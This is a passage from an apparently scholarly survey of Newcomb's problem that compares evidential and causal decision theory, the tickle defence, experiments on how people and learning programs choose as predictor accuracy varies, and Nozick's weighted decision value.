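The causal calculation uses the buyer's probabilities before the choice. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the seller predicted the purchase of the first box and the second, and p₀ the probability that she predicted no purchase. The first box is full unless she predicted that the buyer would buy it, and likewise for the second, so

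U(buying the first box) = (p₀ + p₂) × $3 − $1

U(buying the second box) = (p₀ + p₁) × $3 − $1.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so at least one box has at least a 50 percent chance of being full. Buying that box has a U of at least $0.50. A causal theorist therefore buys a box, but after paying agrees with the seller that it is worth only 75 cents.

The apparent gain of at least $0.50 doesn't depend on the seller's accuracy, but the evidential value of buying does:

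| Seller's accuracy | V(buying a box) | U(buying the better box) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +$0.50 | at least +$0.50 |
| 0.6 | +$0.20 | at least +$0.50 |
| 2/3 | $0 | at least +$0.50 |
| 0.75 | −$0.25 | at least +$0.50 |
| 0.9 | −$0.70 | at least +$0.50 |

When accuracy is above 2/3, buying has a negative V and the theories disagree. As in Newcomb's problem, the threshold depends on the stakes. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a seller who predicts only slightly better than chance can still profit by putting less money in the boxes. At 51 percent accuracy, she could use $2.02 instead of $3. The causal theorist would then expect to gain at least one cent from the better box, while the seller would make an average of about one cent per sale.

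They also add an earlier decision. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A causal theorist knows that they will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so they pay the $0.20. They could have kept all their money by refusing both offers. The evidentialist in Wells's game similarly pays a fee to prevent a later choice that they can already see is bad.

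Revising credences during deliberation helps less here than with Egan's button. As the buyer leans towards either box, the other looks better. The buyer might settle at even odds between the two, but each box would still seem to offer a gain of $0.50, so buying nothing would never look best.

The buyer could avoid the loss by choosing with a coin toss that the seller could not predict. The box they bought would then contain money half the time, and they really would gain $0.50 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that people are usually somewhat predictable even when predictability puts them at a disadvantage. For example, one online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 percent more often than it lost. A seller who could see the buyer toss a coin could also empty both boxes. The toss would then cause a loss, so the causal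 theorist would go back to choosing without it.

Some causal theorists require a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still has the highest U once the agent is sure of making it. Two-boxing passes this test at any accuracy. In the box sale, none of the three options passes. An agent sure of buying one box would prefer the other, and an agent sure of buying neither would expect both to be full and so would prefer to buy one.

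Another possible change is to let the buyer use several probability distributions instead of one and judge each option by the distribution that gives it the lowest expected utility. Each box is probably empty under at least one distribution, so the buyer declines both. Two-boxing remains the right choice in Newcomb's problem because it is better by K under every distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer list this as a modification worth considering and regard it as a substantial change to causal decision theory.

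Some philosophers therefore defend two-boxing without accepting that people should always maximise U. In a case from Spencer and Wells, an agent can take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that together contain $100. A reliable predictor that tries to frustrate the agent has filled the boxes. If it predicted that the agent would take one box, it put all $100 in the other, and if it predicted the envelope, it put $50 in each box. At least one box always has a U of $50 or more, by the same reasoning as in the box sale, but Spencer and Wells think the agent should take the envelope. They still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the agent there knows which act has the higher actual value.

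Gallow (2020) proposes a revised causal theory in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that separates two kinds of news. In outline, agents should consider news about whether an act would make things better or worse, and ignore news about how good things already are. One-boxing is good news only about what is already in the box, so the predictor's accuracy gives no reason to leave the thousand behind. Pressing Egan's button, by contrast, is bad news about what pressing would do. Once the probability of being a psychopath given pressing exceeds 10 percent, the expected loss from pressing exceeds the expected gain, even if pressing would probably turn out well. Buying a box from the seller is also bad news of this kind, compared with walking away, once her accuracy exceeds 2/3.

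## The view that self-knowledge removes weak correlations

V and U both depend on the agent's own probabilities, which may not reflect a correlation that holds across a population. Suppose the predictor relies on a trait that people can detect in themselves. An agent who knows their own trait can work out the likely forecast before choosing, so the choice provides no further evidence about the box. Taking both boxes then maximizes V as well as U. Some defenders of evidential decision theory have argued on this basis that it agrees with causal decision theory for any agent with enough self-knowledge.

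### The smoking lesion

The argument grew out of cases about illness. In one example from Nozick's 1969 paper, a gene causes both a terrible disease in middle age and a preference for an academic career, and someone who may carry the gene is deciding whether to go to graduate school. Most writers now use the smoking lesion, which *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) credits to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 percent of them lung cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. Neal knows of nobody who denies that someone with this choice who enjoys smoking should smoke. Yet V seems to be higher for abstaining, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. In the earlier textbook example, where the probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining, V is −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining.

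*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the usual evidentialist reply. The harmful gene or lesion makes people smoke by making them want to smoke. Someone who notices a strong desire for a cigarette therefore already has evidence of a higher cancer risk, and smoking adds no further evidence. If their probability of cancer is 0.8 whether or not they smoke, V is −7 for smoking and −8 for abstaining. Someone who feels no such desire might put the probability at 0.2 either way, which makes V −1 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. In both cases V is higher for smoking by 1, the value of the pleasure.

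Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name with an agent who feels a tickle in the left little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box. The tickle *screens off* the choice from the contents of the box. In symbols, a known fact T screens off an act A from a state S when

P(S | A and T) = P(S | T).

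Once the agent knows T, the probability of a full box is the same for both choices, so d is zero and V is K higher for two-boxing than for one-boxing.

### Beliefs and desires as the tickle

Agents facing Newcomb's problem do not usually feel anything in their fingers. The American philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent always has a substitute, which later writers named the metatickle: knowledge of their own beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives the argument in a few lines. Let C be the common cause of the choice and the forecast, perhaps some feature of the agent's brain, and let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Eells assumes that C can influence a rational choice only by way of those beliefs and desires. It follows that

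P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).

An agent who knows T gives it a probability of 1, so T can be omitted from the conditions, and P(A | C) equals P(A | not C). Independence is symmetric, so P(C | A) also equals P(C | not A). The choice is therefore no longer evidence about the common cause, or about anything connected to the choice only through that cause, such as the contents of the box.

In *Rational Decision and Causality*, Eells concluded that evidential decision theory gives the same prescriptions as causal decision theory, both in the supposed counterexamples and in general. This argument assumed that the effects of a common cause are independent of each other given the cause. In 1986, Eells and Sober dropped this assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory* and based the defence on the nature of rational deliberation instead. The central premise, as stated in *Impartiality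 and Causal Decision Theory* (1988), is that a rational agent's choices depend only on their beliefs, desires and rational deliberation, and that the agent knows this.

Jeffrey reached a similar position without mentioning common causes. He held that people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation, so an agent should judge each option as they will see it once they have decided. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes his slogan: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." Suppose the predictor is right 60 percent of the time. An agent who has decided to take one box thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it is full, and if the decision carries all the evidence, also taking the other box would not change that. V is then $600,000 for taking one box and $601,000 for taking both. After a decision to take both, the figures are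 $400,000 for one box and $401,000 for both, so two-boxing is the only decision the agent would still endorse after making it.

Jeffrey defended this rule in 1981 but had lost confidence in it by 1983. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had suggested a Prisoner's Dilemma in which whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision to confess would probably stop the other too. One prisoner's act is then still evidence about the other prisoner after the decision, and the rule recommends staying silent.

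### How nearly complete the screening must be

The tickle defence applies most strongly to weak predictors, because they tend to use crude traits such as age, education or nationality, which people know about themselves. Modest accuracy also makes it easier for agents to regard themselves as exceptions. Neal points out that someone facing a 90 percent accurate predictor might think they have a characteristic, shared by fewer than a tenth of the population, that makes the predictor's general record irrelevant to them. It is harder to believe that one is among the 0.01 percent of people whom a 99.99 percent accurate predictor gets wrong.

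But even a very accurate predictor can rely on an obvious trait. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99 percent of the time, asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant is one, and she knows that nearly all her fellow students take both boxes, so she can infer that Cassandra left the opaque box empty. She learns nothing more from her own choice, so taking both boxes has the higher V despite Cassandra's record.

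The following example shows how much self-knowledge a weak correlation can survive. Two groups of equal size take one box at rates of 60 and 40 percent. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the first group and two-boxing for everyone in the second, so it is right 60 percent of the time about each choice. An agent who knows all this but has no idea which group they belong to has a d of 0.2. An agent who knows their group has a d of zero, because they know what is in the box. Between these extremes, let g be the agent's probability of belonging to the first group. Then

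P(full | one-boxing) = 0.6g / (0.6g + 0.4(1 − g))

P(full | two-boxing) = 0.4g / (0.4g + 0.6(1 − g)).

| Probability of being in the first group (g) | P(full), given one-boxing | P(full), given two-boxing | d | One-boxing's lead under V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | $199,000 |
| 90% | 0.931 | 0.857 | 0.074 | about $72,900 |
| 99% | 0.9933 | 0.9851 | 0.0082 | about $7,200 |
| 99.9% | 0.99933 | 0.99850 | 0.0008 | about −$170 |
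| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 | −$1,000 |

An agent who is 99 percent sure of belonging to the first group is almost certain that the box is full, yet V still favours taking only one box. Taking one box would reduce the chance that the agent is in the second group from 1 percent to about 0.7 percent, and taking both would raise it to about 1.5 percent. The difference is worth about $8,200. V and U favour different choices until the agent is about 99.88 percent sure. The values of d and the lead are the same for an agent equally confident of being in the second group.

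People are usually more than 99.88 percent sure where they were born or whether they have studied philosophy, so a predictor that openly uses such traits cannot make the two theories disagree. Few people could be that sure of their brain volume or of how strongly they are inclined to take one box. The required certainty is lower when the prizes are less extreme. If the opaque box might hold $10,000 instead of $1 million, V favours two-boxing for anyone more than about 86 percent sure of their group.

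Weak correlations are also easier to screen off for a mathematical reason. Suppose the two groups one-box at rates of 99 and 1 percent, which makes the predictor 99 percent accurate. Taking both boxes is so rare in the first group that doing so would reduce an agent's confidence in belonging to it from 99.9 to 91 percent. An agent who starts out 99.9 percent sure therefore still has a d of about 0.09, and one-boxing leads by about $89,000 under V. The agent would have to be about 99.999 percent sure to end the disagreement.

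### What Neal's participants should believe

The agent in the two-group example knows how the predictor treats each group. A real participant might know which category they are in but not how its members usually choose, and so not know the forecast. Neal calculates what such participants should believe when the predictor sorts people into categories and is right 70 percent of the time about each choice.

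His participants begin by treating every possible rate of one-boxing in each category as equally likely. They rule out combinations of rates under which the predictor could not be 70 percent accurate. They then count their own choice as evidence about people in their category, and so about the forecast. When the categories are the same size, nothing distinguishes one from another, so a participant should think the forecast has exactly a 0.7 chance of being right, whichever choice they make. The same holds if participants don't know their category, which is plausible when the predictor uses brain measurements or gene variants.

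The probability that the forecast is right also depends on the sizes of the categories. If one category contains 80 percent of people and the other 20 percent, it is 0.717 for someone in the larger category and 0.631 for someone in the smaller. Weighted by size, these probabilities average to the predictor's overall accuracy of 0.7. A predictor can be less accurate about a small category with little effect on its overall accuracy.

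Neal also considers facts that a participant knows but the predictor might not, such as that the participant has read Nozick's paper or developed a headache while deliberating. In one calculation, the predictor's two categories are equal in size, but the participant has a characteristic that only 20 percent of people share and that the predictor ignores. The probability that the forecast is right falls to 0.562.

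The most lopsided result occurs when participants have definite expectations about the categories. They expect most people in both categories to take two boxes, but expect this more strongly of the larger one, which again contains 80 percent of people. A participant in the smaller category should then suspect that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for people like them, because it must forecast one-boxing for someone to be right about 70 percent of one-boxers. The probability that the forecast is right is 0.769 if this participant takes one box and 0.287 if they take both.

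| Participant, when overall accuracy is 0.7 | P(forecast right), given one-boxing | P(forecast right), given two-boxing | d | One-boxing's lead under V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing distinguishes the categories | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.400 | $399,000 |
| In the larger category (80%) | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.434 | $433,000 |
| In the smaller category (20%) | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.262 | $261,000 |
| Has a private characteristic shared by 20% | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.124 | $123,000 |
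| In the smaller category, with definite expectations | 0.769 | 0.287 | 0.056 | $55,000 |

Neal uses these calculations to check whether participants should believe that the predictor's overall accuracy applies to them. In the bottom row's case, they clearly should not. But V and U still disagree there, because the average of 0.769 and 0.287 is 0.528, which is above the threshold of 0.5005. The participant thinks the box is probably full either way, with probability 0.769 given one-boxing and 0.713 given two-boxing, but the difference of 5.6 percentage points is worth $56,000.

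As with Alice and Sue, these correlations persist because the participants know little about how people like them choose. The predictor can preserve the correlations by keeping its categories secret, as Neal suggests, or by choosing categories that participants know very little about.

### Traits and desires that agents cannot detect

Eells's argument requires agents to know their own beliefs and desires, and many psychologists would deny that people do. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, part of the commentary on Ahmed's book, Schwarz argues that even a perfectly rational agent might lack this knowledge. Decision theory requires an agent to choose the best act given their actual beliefs and desires, and an agent could always do this without being able to say what those beliefs and desires are.

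Schwarz describes a smoking case in which the tickle defence fails because the agent lacks the self-knowledge it requires. A gene causes cancer and also causes a craving so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. The agent does not have the gene and only slightly prefers smoking, but cannot tell by introspection that their desire is weak. Everyone with the gene smokes, so abstaining would be excellent evidence of not having it, and V therefore recommends abstaining.

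Perhaps deliberation itself would reveal the desire, since an agent who finds themselves deciding to smoke learns how much they want to. Schwarz replies that this information comes too late. While the agent is undecided, smoking is still evidence of cancer. Once they are certain they will smoke, the probability of cancer given abstaining is undefined, so the two options can't be compared.

Skyrms examined the same suggestion by modelling deliberation as a gradual process. The agent's probability of two-boxing, x, rises whenever V is higher for two-boxing and falls whenever V is higher for one-boxing. As the agent becomes surer of either choice, they learn more about themselves, and d shrinks towards zero. Huttegger explains that deliberation in this model can stop before the agent is certain, at the point where the two acts have the same V. In Newcomb's problem, this happens when d has fallen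 to r.

The predictor's accuracy determines where this happens. Suppose, for example, that d equals 4x(1 − x) times its value when the agent is evenly split. With a 60 percent accurate predictor, that value is 0.2, and an agent who starts out undecided stops at about 99.87 percent sure of one-boxing. With a 50.1 percent accurate predictor, the value is 0.002, and the agent stops at about 85 percent. Below an accuracy of 50.05 percent, nothing stops the agent from becoming certain of two-boxing.

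Huttegger thinks Skyrms's agents stop deliberating too soon. If the choice and the forecast are still correlated, the agent may have more to learn, even when the two acts look equally good. In Huttegger's own model, d shrinks to zero whatever the agent is inclined to do. An agent may lean towards one box at first but always ends up taking both. For this to happen, d only has to fall to r, not to zero. That means halving d if the predictor is 50.1 percent accurate, but dividing it by 200 if the predictor is 60 percent accurate.

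Huttegger accepts that some agents will never gain enough self-knowledge to remove the correlation, such as those who believe the predictor knows more about how they decide than they do. At the usual stakes, even a slight suspicion of this kind is enough to make V favor one-boxing. Suppose an agent is 99 percent sure that the predictor uses only a trait they know they have, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it uses a hidden trait with a d of 0.2. The average d is then 0.002, and V is $1,000 higher for one-boxing than for two-boxing.

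Neal suggests that the common cause might instead influence which decision theory people follow. In his story, everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking's link with cancer isn't causal. The lesion makes people more likely to reason as causal theorists do, and so to smoke. Because everyone has the same desires, knowing one's own gives no evidence about the lesion, and only the final decision does. Eells had dismissed such cases, arguing that rational people all use the correct rule. Neal answers that decades of argument over Newcomb's problem show that many careful people can be wrong about decision theory. He still thinks people in the story should smoke, and regards it as a case where maximizing V leads to the wrong choice.

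### Ahmed's position and the causal response

An evidentialist can accept the tickle defence and still one-box. Ahmed defends one-boxing, but he uses the tickle defence to explain why Susan, the smoker in his version of the lesion case, should smoke. According to Schwarz, Ahmed thinks that most supposedly realistic Newcomb problems fail in similar ways, except for some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Newcomb's own problem, Ahmed assumes that agents have no evidence that relevantly distinguishes them from everyone else who faces it. This rules out a revealing tickle, so the correlation remains and V favours one-boxing.

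Ahmed also applies the defence to Shafir and Tversky's experiment. He suggests that the participants thought the computer program had identified the causes of their initial inclinations. If so, choosing would have given no further evidence to those who knew which way they were leaning, and taking both boxes would have been rational for them under both theories. Neal agrees with the inference but sees little reason to think that the participants believed this about the program. He also finds Ahmed inconsistent. Ahmed considers it absurd that a lesion could work by changing people's decision rule, but his argument about the Prisoner's Dilemma relies on a similar influence on how the players deliberate.

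Causal theorists can accept much of the tickle defence and still deny that it makes their theory unnecessary. Neal doubts that a noticeable craving is why people think Susan should smoke. He suspects that they reason causally and add the tickle afterwards as an explanation. Sobel objects that V and U can rank the options differently even after the correlation has gone. In his example, a cinemagoer wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. The cinema flashes a subliminal message whenever there is popcorn, and the cinemagoer expects to go to the lobby only if the message influences them. Going is therefore strong evidence of popcorn, and it has the higher V. As the cinemagoer becomes certain of going, they also become certain that there is popcorn whether or not they go, so the choice is no longer evidence. Going still has the higher V, though Sobel thinks the trip is plainly pointless.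 Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty because two-boxing is dominant.

Lewis conceded that, according to the tickle defence, no Newcomb problem can arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, and he accepted that the defence establishes this. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Such people may be influenced by something other than their beliefs and desires, or may not know exactly how strong these are before they act. When one prize is a thousand times the other, a small gap in self-knowledge is enough to create a Newcomb problem for them, as it is for the agent who is 99 percent sure of their group.

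## How people and learning programs choose as accuracy varies

Few people facing the two boxes would calculate V or U, so experiments are needed to find out whether their choices change near the threshold. Nozick's 1969 conjecture that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6 implies that their choices do not change there. Neal thinks Nozick was mistaken and that many people would take one box. Leslie's dissent refutes "everyone" but does not show how many others would take one box.

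If everyone maximised V and took the stated accuracy to apply to themselves, they would all two-box below an accuracy of 0.5005 and one-box above it. If everyone maximised U, nobody would one-box at any accuracy. A mixed population would show a smaller jump at 0.5005, and if Nozick was right, the change would come somewhere above 0.6. Experimenters could test this by offering several groups the same prizes, telling each group a different accuracy and comparing their choices, but there is very little evidence of this kind. In each of the experiments below, the experimenters used a single accuracy or stated none.

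### A program that was never written

Shafir and Tversky reported their experiment with the fictitious computer program in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). The sure prize was 20 points, and the opaque box held either 250 points or nothing. Participants read that 92 percent of the people who took only the opaque box had found the 250 points, compared with 17 percent of those who took both. So a is 0.92, b is 0.17, and d is 0.75, far above the stakes ratio of 20/250, or 0.08. V is 230 points for one-boxing and 62.5 for two-boxing. Of the 40 participants, 26 (65 percent) took one box.

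The result cannot show at what accuracy people would switch, because an evidentialist would also have taken one box if the figures had been 55 and 46 percent. Neal lists further weaknesses. He estimates the stakes at around a dollar, and the session took about 40 minutes, so participants had little reason to think hard or doubt what they read. In a sample of 40, chance could also move the 65 percent by 15 points in either direction.

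In Shafir and Tversky's Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, some people cooperated when they did not know what the other player had done, but defected when they knew, whether the other player had cooperated or defected. They suggested that uncertainty had a similar effect in Newcomb's problem, and that the one-boxers were not calculating V but acting as if their choice could influence the box, without believing that it could. If uncertainty alone can have this effect, some people should one-box even when the forecast is worthless.

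### The same accuracy, different majorities

Small changes in presentation can greatly change people's choices. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two experiments about a game show in which a host offers the contestant $1,000. A machine has already paid $1,000,000 into the contestant's bank account if it forecast that they would refuse. It has made two million forecasts without an error. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused the $1,000, which amounts to one-boxing, compared with 31 of 92 in the second.

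Both experiments used the same prizes and the same record for the machine. The second version added a sentence saying that the machine collects its information before the show, to discourage the idea that the choice affects the forecast. It also had four comprehension questions instead of two, so that participants had to consider what they would win if the machine was wrong, and the researchers recruited through a different website. They suspect that the extra questions mattered most. In both experiments they excluded about 71 percent of recruits, mostly for failing checks of attention or understanding, so the general public may not choose as either majority did.

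The researchers propose that people tend to treat an extremely strong correlation as a causal connection, even if they would not call it one. If so, Nozick's conjecture might be roughly right. A predictor that is right 60 percent of the time would produce too weak a correlation to have this effect, even though d would be 200 times the stakes ratio. The experiments could not test this, because the machine never made a mistake.

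The researchers tested whether two-boxers agree with Lewis that one-boxing is good news but a bad choice. They asked participants to imagine waking up with no memory of what they had chosen, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken the thousand, even though the machine's accuracy meant they had almost certainly missed the million. These two-boxers may have been ignoring the correlation between choice and prediction altogether, in which case a change in accuracy would make no difference to them.

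### When people guess the accuracy themselves

The closest thing to a test of Nozick's figure is an experiment that did not state the predictor's accuracy. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people a sure $1 and a box that held either $3 or nothing. Some participants believed an AI system had forecast their choice, while for others a random device filled the box. After choosing, participants in the larger of two such experiments estimated how often the predictor would match their choice in 100 new attempts. Those facing the AI guessed about 62 on average.

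Naito and Shirado give the evidential threshold for these prizes as 2/3. At an accuracy of 0.62, V is $1.86 for one-boxing and $2.14 for two-boxing, so both theories favour taking both boxes. Yet 42 to 45 percent of these participants took only one. Since so many people one-boxed here, it is hard to believe that everyone would two-box at 0.6 with the usual prizes, which reward one-boxing far more.

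| Predictor | What participants knew about its accuracy | Threshold accuracy | Share who one-boxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program, 1992 | right about 92% of one-boxers and 83% of two-boxers | 0.54 | 65% |
| Game-show machine, first version | no errors in two million forecasts | 0.5005 | 85% |
| Game-show machine, second version | no errors in two million forecasts | 0.5005 | 34% |
| AI system | nothing (average guess about 62%) | 0.667 | 41–45% |
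| Random device | it made no forecast | 0.667 | 15–26% |

In the bottom row, between 15 and 26 percent of people gave up a dollar when the contents of the box had nothing to do with them, a choice that neither theory recommends. So if a future test found that 20 percent of people one-boxed with a 60 percent accurate predictor, that would not show that any of them were responding to the correlation.

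Some participants facing the AI did not reason evidentially either. One explained, "I tried to do the opposite that the AI could predict." But if the AI had predicted two-boxing, the box would be empty, and taking it alone would win nothing. Another participant did reason evidentially, arguing that with a highly accurate AI, the only way to get the most money was to give up the safe dollar.

If the threshold explained who one-boxed, one-boxers should have thought the AI more accurate than two-boxers did. Naito and Shirado found no statistically significant difference. But they asked each person only about the choice that person had made, which is not ideal for testing this. A one-boxer who answered 62 might have thought the AI would forecast one-boxing 62 times in 100 whichever choice the person made, which would make d zero.

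Naito and Shirado also fitted models to the choices and scored each one, with a lower score meaning a better fit. A model in which people ignore the correlation scored 729, one in which they apply the evidential formula to their own estimate of accuracy scored 716, and a mixture of the two scored 713. The researchers conclude that people probably use both kinds of reasoning. But judging by the published rates, a simpler model would fit better than all three, with a score of about 670. It assigns one rate of one-boxing to everyone facing the AI and another to everyone facing the random device, without using anyone's estimate of accuracy.

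In a further experiment, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the result after each round. The AI always forecast one-boxing for about half of them and two-boxing for the rest. Its forecasts did not depend on anything about the person, so d was zero. In the group always forecast to two-box, whose box was therefore always empty, one-boxing gradually fell to 31 percent by the last round, while the other group's rate stayed about the same. The AI's overall hit rate therefore rose from 51 to 59 percent, although its forecasting method had not changed.

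The people with the empty box also raised their estimate of the AI's accuracy by about one percentage point a round, even as they one-boxed less. If people compared a single accuracy figure with the threshold, we would expect them to one-box more as their estimate rose. The result makes sense if they were learning what each choice paid, because an evidentialist has no reason to give up the dollar for a box that is always empty.

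### Similarity between strangers

The psychologist Ilan Fischer has proposed, as described in the University of Delaware thesis *The Role of Perceived Similarity in Social Dilemmas*, that people's willingness to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on how likely they think the other player is to make the same choice, and on a "similarity threshold". This threshold depends on the payoffs and matches the accuracy above which V, the evidential expected utility, favours cooperating.

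Unlike the Newcomb experiments, the thesis varied both quantities. Volunteers first rated 125 photographs of faces for similarity to themselves and for trustworthiness. New participants then said how likely they would be to cooperate with a pictured partner in each of 54 trials, which combined different levels of similarity with different thresholds. Similarity and the threshold both affected the answers, and similarity still had an effect after the analysis controlled for trustworthiness.

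Fischer's hypothesis also predicts that similarity and the payoffs will interact. For example, raising the probability of a matching choice from 0.5 to 0.7 should change many people's choices when the threshold is 0.6 but few when it is 0.9. The thesis found no evidence of an interaction. Participants seem to have responded to similarity and to the payoffs separately, without comparing one with the other. However, ratings of faces are a rough substitute for probabilities, so the thesis could not establish which partners a participant placed above the threshold.

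### Programs whose policy the predictor can read

A computer program can follow the threshold exactly if its designers set the problem up in the right way. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested a program on a Newcomb problem with prizes of $10 and $1. The program chooses a policy, which here is a probability x of one-boxing, and then picks an act at random with that probability. The predictor reads the policy, but does not see which act the program will pick. It forecasts one-boxing with probability

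x(2p − 1) + (1 − p),

where p is what Aryal and colleagues call its accuracy. The program's average reward is then

10 × [x(2p − 1) + (1 − p)] + (1 − x) = 11 − 10p + x(20p − 11).

The reward rises with x when p is above 0.55, the evidential threshold for a stakes ratio of 0.1, and falls with x when p is below that threshold.

| p | Always two-boxing (x = 0) | One-boxing half the time (x = 0.5) | Always one-boxing (x = 1) |
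|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $6.00 | $5.50 | $5.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.6 | $5.00 | $5.50 | $6.00 |
| 0.9 | $2.00 | $5.50 | $9.00 |
| 1 | $1.00 | $5.50 | $10.00 |

The program two-boxed when the predictor's accuracy was below 0.55 and one-boxed when it was above. An infra-Bayesian agent normally judges each policy by its worst expected reward across several hypotheses about the world, but here the designers had given it the sizes of the prizes and the predictor's accuracy. It therefore had nothing to learn, and its success shows only that it did the arithmetic correctly.

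In this set-up, p equals accuracy in the usual sense only when the program always makes the same choice. If the program one-boxes at random half the time, even a predictor with a p of 1 will match its choice only half the time.

A program that has to learn from its rewards may do much worse. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by James Bell and others about programs that learn by estimating the value of each act. Against predictors of this kind, such programs can settle only on ratifiable policies, which may not be the best. Suppose that p is 0.9 and the program currently one-boxes half the time. The box is full in half the rounds whichever act the program picks, so one-boxing earns an average of $5 and two-boxing $6. The program therefore shifts towards two-boxing. Once it one-boxes only a tenth of the time, the box is full in 18 percent of rounds, and the averages fall to $1.80 and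 $2.80. Two-boxing always averages $1 more, so the program ends up two-boxing every time and earning $2 a round, when it could have earned $9 by one-boxing every time.

A program with a longer memory can learn the opposite. Suppose it one-boxed 90 percent of the time in half its rounds and 10 percent of the time in the other half. If it pools all its results, one-boxing has earned $7.56 on average and two-boxing $3.44, because most of the one-boxing happened when the box was usually full. Yet two-boxing earned $1 more on average within each period, just as defectors did better within each of the two groups in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example.

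Aryal and colleagues say that a causal agent would two-box here and miss the larger reward, which is true if the agent considers the choice only after the predictor has filled the box. But a causal theorist who could choose the policy before the predictor reads it would also choose one-boxing whenever p was above 0.55, because the policy affects what goes into the box and U would be higher for one-boxing. Someone in Newcomb's original problem chooses once, after the forecast, and has no later rounds to influence, so the program's earnings do not show what that person should do.

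### Popular choices and rational ones

A well-designed survey could settle Nozick's conjecture about what people would do and test Neal's hope that everyone will find two-boxing clearly correct once they picture a realistic predictor. It could not show which choice is rational. The student who reasoned that she should not study would be mistaken even if most of her classmates agreed. Lewis expected many people to one-box and thought they were wrong, and an evidentialist can likewise think that anyone who two-boxes when the predictor is 60 percent accurate is wrong.

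## Views on which the right choice depends on accuracy

Someone who would take both boxes from a 60 percent accurate predictor, but only the opaque box from a 99 percent accurate one, follows neither V nor U. At the usual stakes, V favours one-boxing in both cases and U favours two-boxing in both. Nozick expected roughly this pattern of choices from people in 1969, when he presumed that everyone would two-box at 0.6. Neal quotes him as saying it was "crucial that the predictor is almost certain to be correct". A theory that endorses the pattern has to explain why the right choice changes at an accuracy well above 0.5005.

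### Giving both calculations some weight

Nozick offered such a theory in a 1993 book, *The Nature of Rationality*. He proposed that an agent should maximise "decision value", a weighted combination of evidential and causal expected utility. (His full formula also has a term for what an act symbolises, which plays no part here.) With w for the weight on V and the rest of the weight on U,

DV(A) = w × V(A) + (1 − w) × U(A).

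One-boxing leads by dM − K under V and trails by K under U. Its lead in decision value is therefore

w(dM − K) − (1 − w)K = wdM − K.

Both theories count the lost thousand in full, but only V counts the correlation with the million, so w multiplies dM and leaves K alone. One-boxing wins when d is greater than r/w, or in terms of accuracy when

p > (1 + r/w) / 2.

| Weight on V (w) | Accuracy above which one-boxing wins |
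|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5005 |
| 0.5 | 0.501 |
| 0.1 | 0.505 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 0.005 | 0.6 |
| 0.00125 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 or less | none |

With the usual prizes, even a small weight on V can be enough to make an agent take one box. An agent who gives U nine times as much weight as V still takes one box when the predictor is 51 percent accurate. To keep two-boxing up to 60 percent accuracy, an agent must give V a weight of at most 0.005, which means giving U at least 199 times as much weight. To switch to one-boxing by 99 percent accuracy, the agent must also give V a weight above about 0.00102. Nozick's formula can therefore reproduce the pattern he expected, but only for an agent who is very nearly a causal theorist.

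Such a weight gives odd results when the prizes change. If the opaque box might hold $10,000 instead of a million, an agent with a w of 0.005 would take both boxes even from a perfect predictor, because r/w would be 20 and d cannot exceed 1. Someone who would one-box for $10,000 against a 99 percent accurate predictor needs a w above 0.102, and with the usual prizes must then one-box at any accuracy above about 0.505. So no single weight lets a person one-box in that case and also two-box with the usual prizes at an accuracy of 0.6, unless the curvature of the person's utility accounts for the difference.

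The main argument for weighting decision principles comes from changing the sure prize. Schmidtz and Wright report Nozick's view that it is unreasonable to be absolutely confident in any one principle, and they support it with two variations on the puzzle. Someone absolutely confident in dominance reasoning would take both boxes even if the transparent one held only a dollar, while someone absolutely confident in expected utility calculated from conditional probabilities would leave the transparent box even if it held nearly a million.

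Suppose the predictor is 99 percent accurate, so dM is $980,000. If the transparent box holds $1, one-boxing has the higher decision value for any w above about one in a million. If it holds $970,000, V still favours one-boxing by $10,000, but one-boxing has the higher decision value only if w is above about 0.99. Anyone whose w lies between those two values will one-box when the transparent box holds $1 and two-box when it holds $970,000, which is what many people would want to do.

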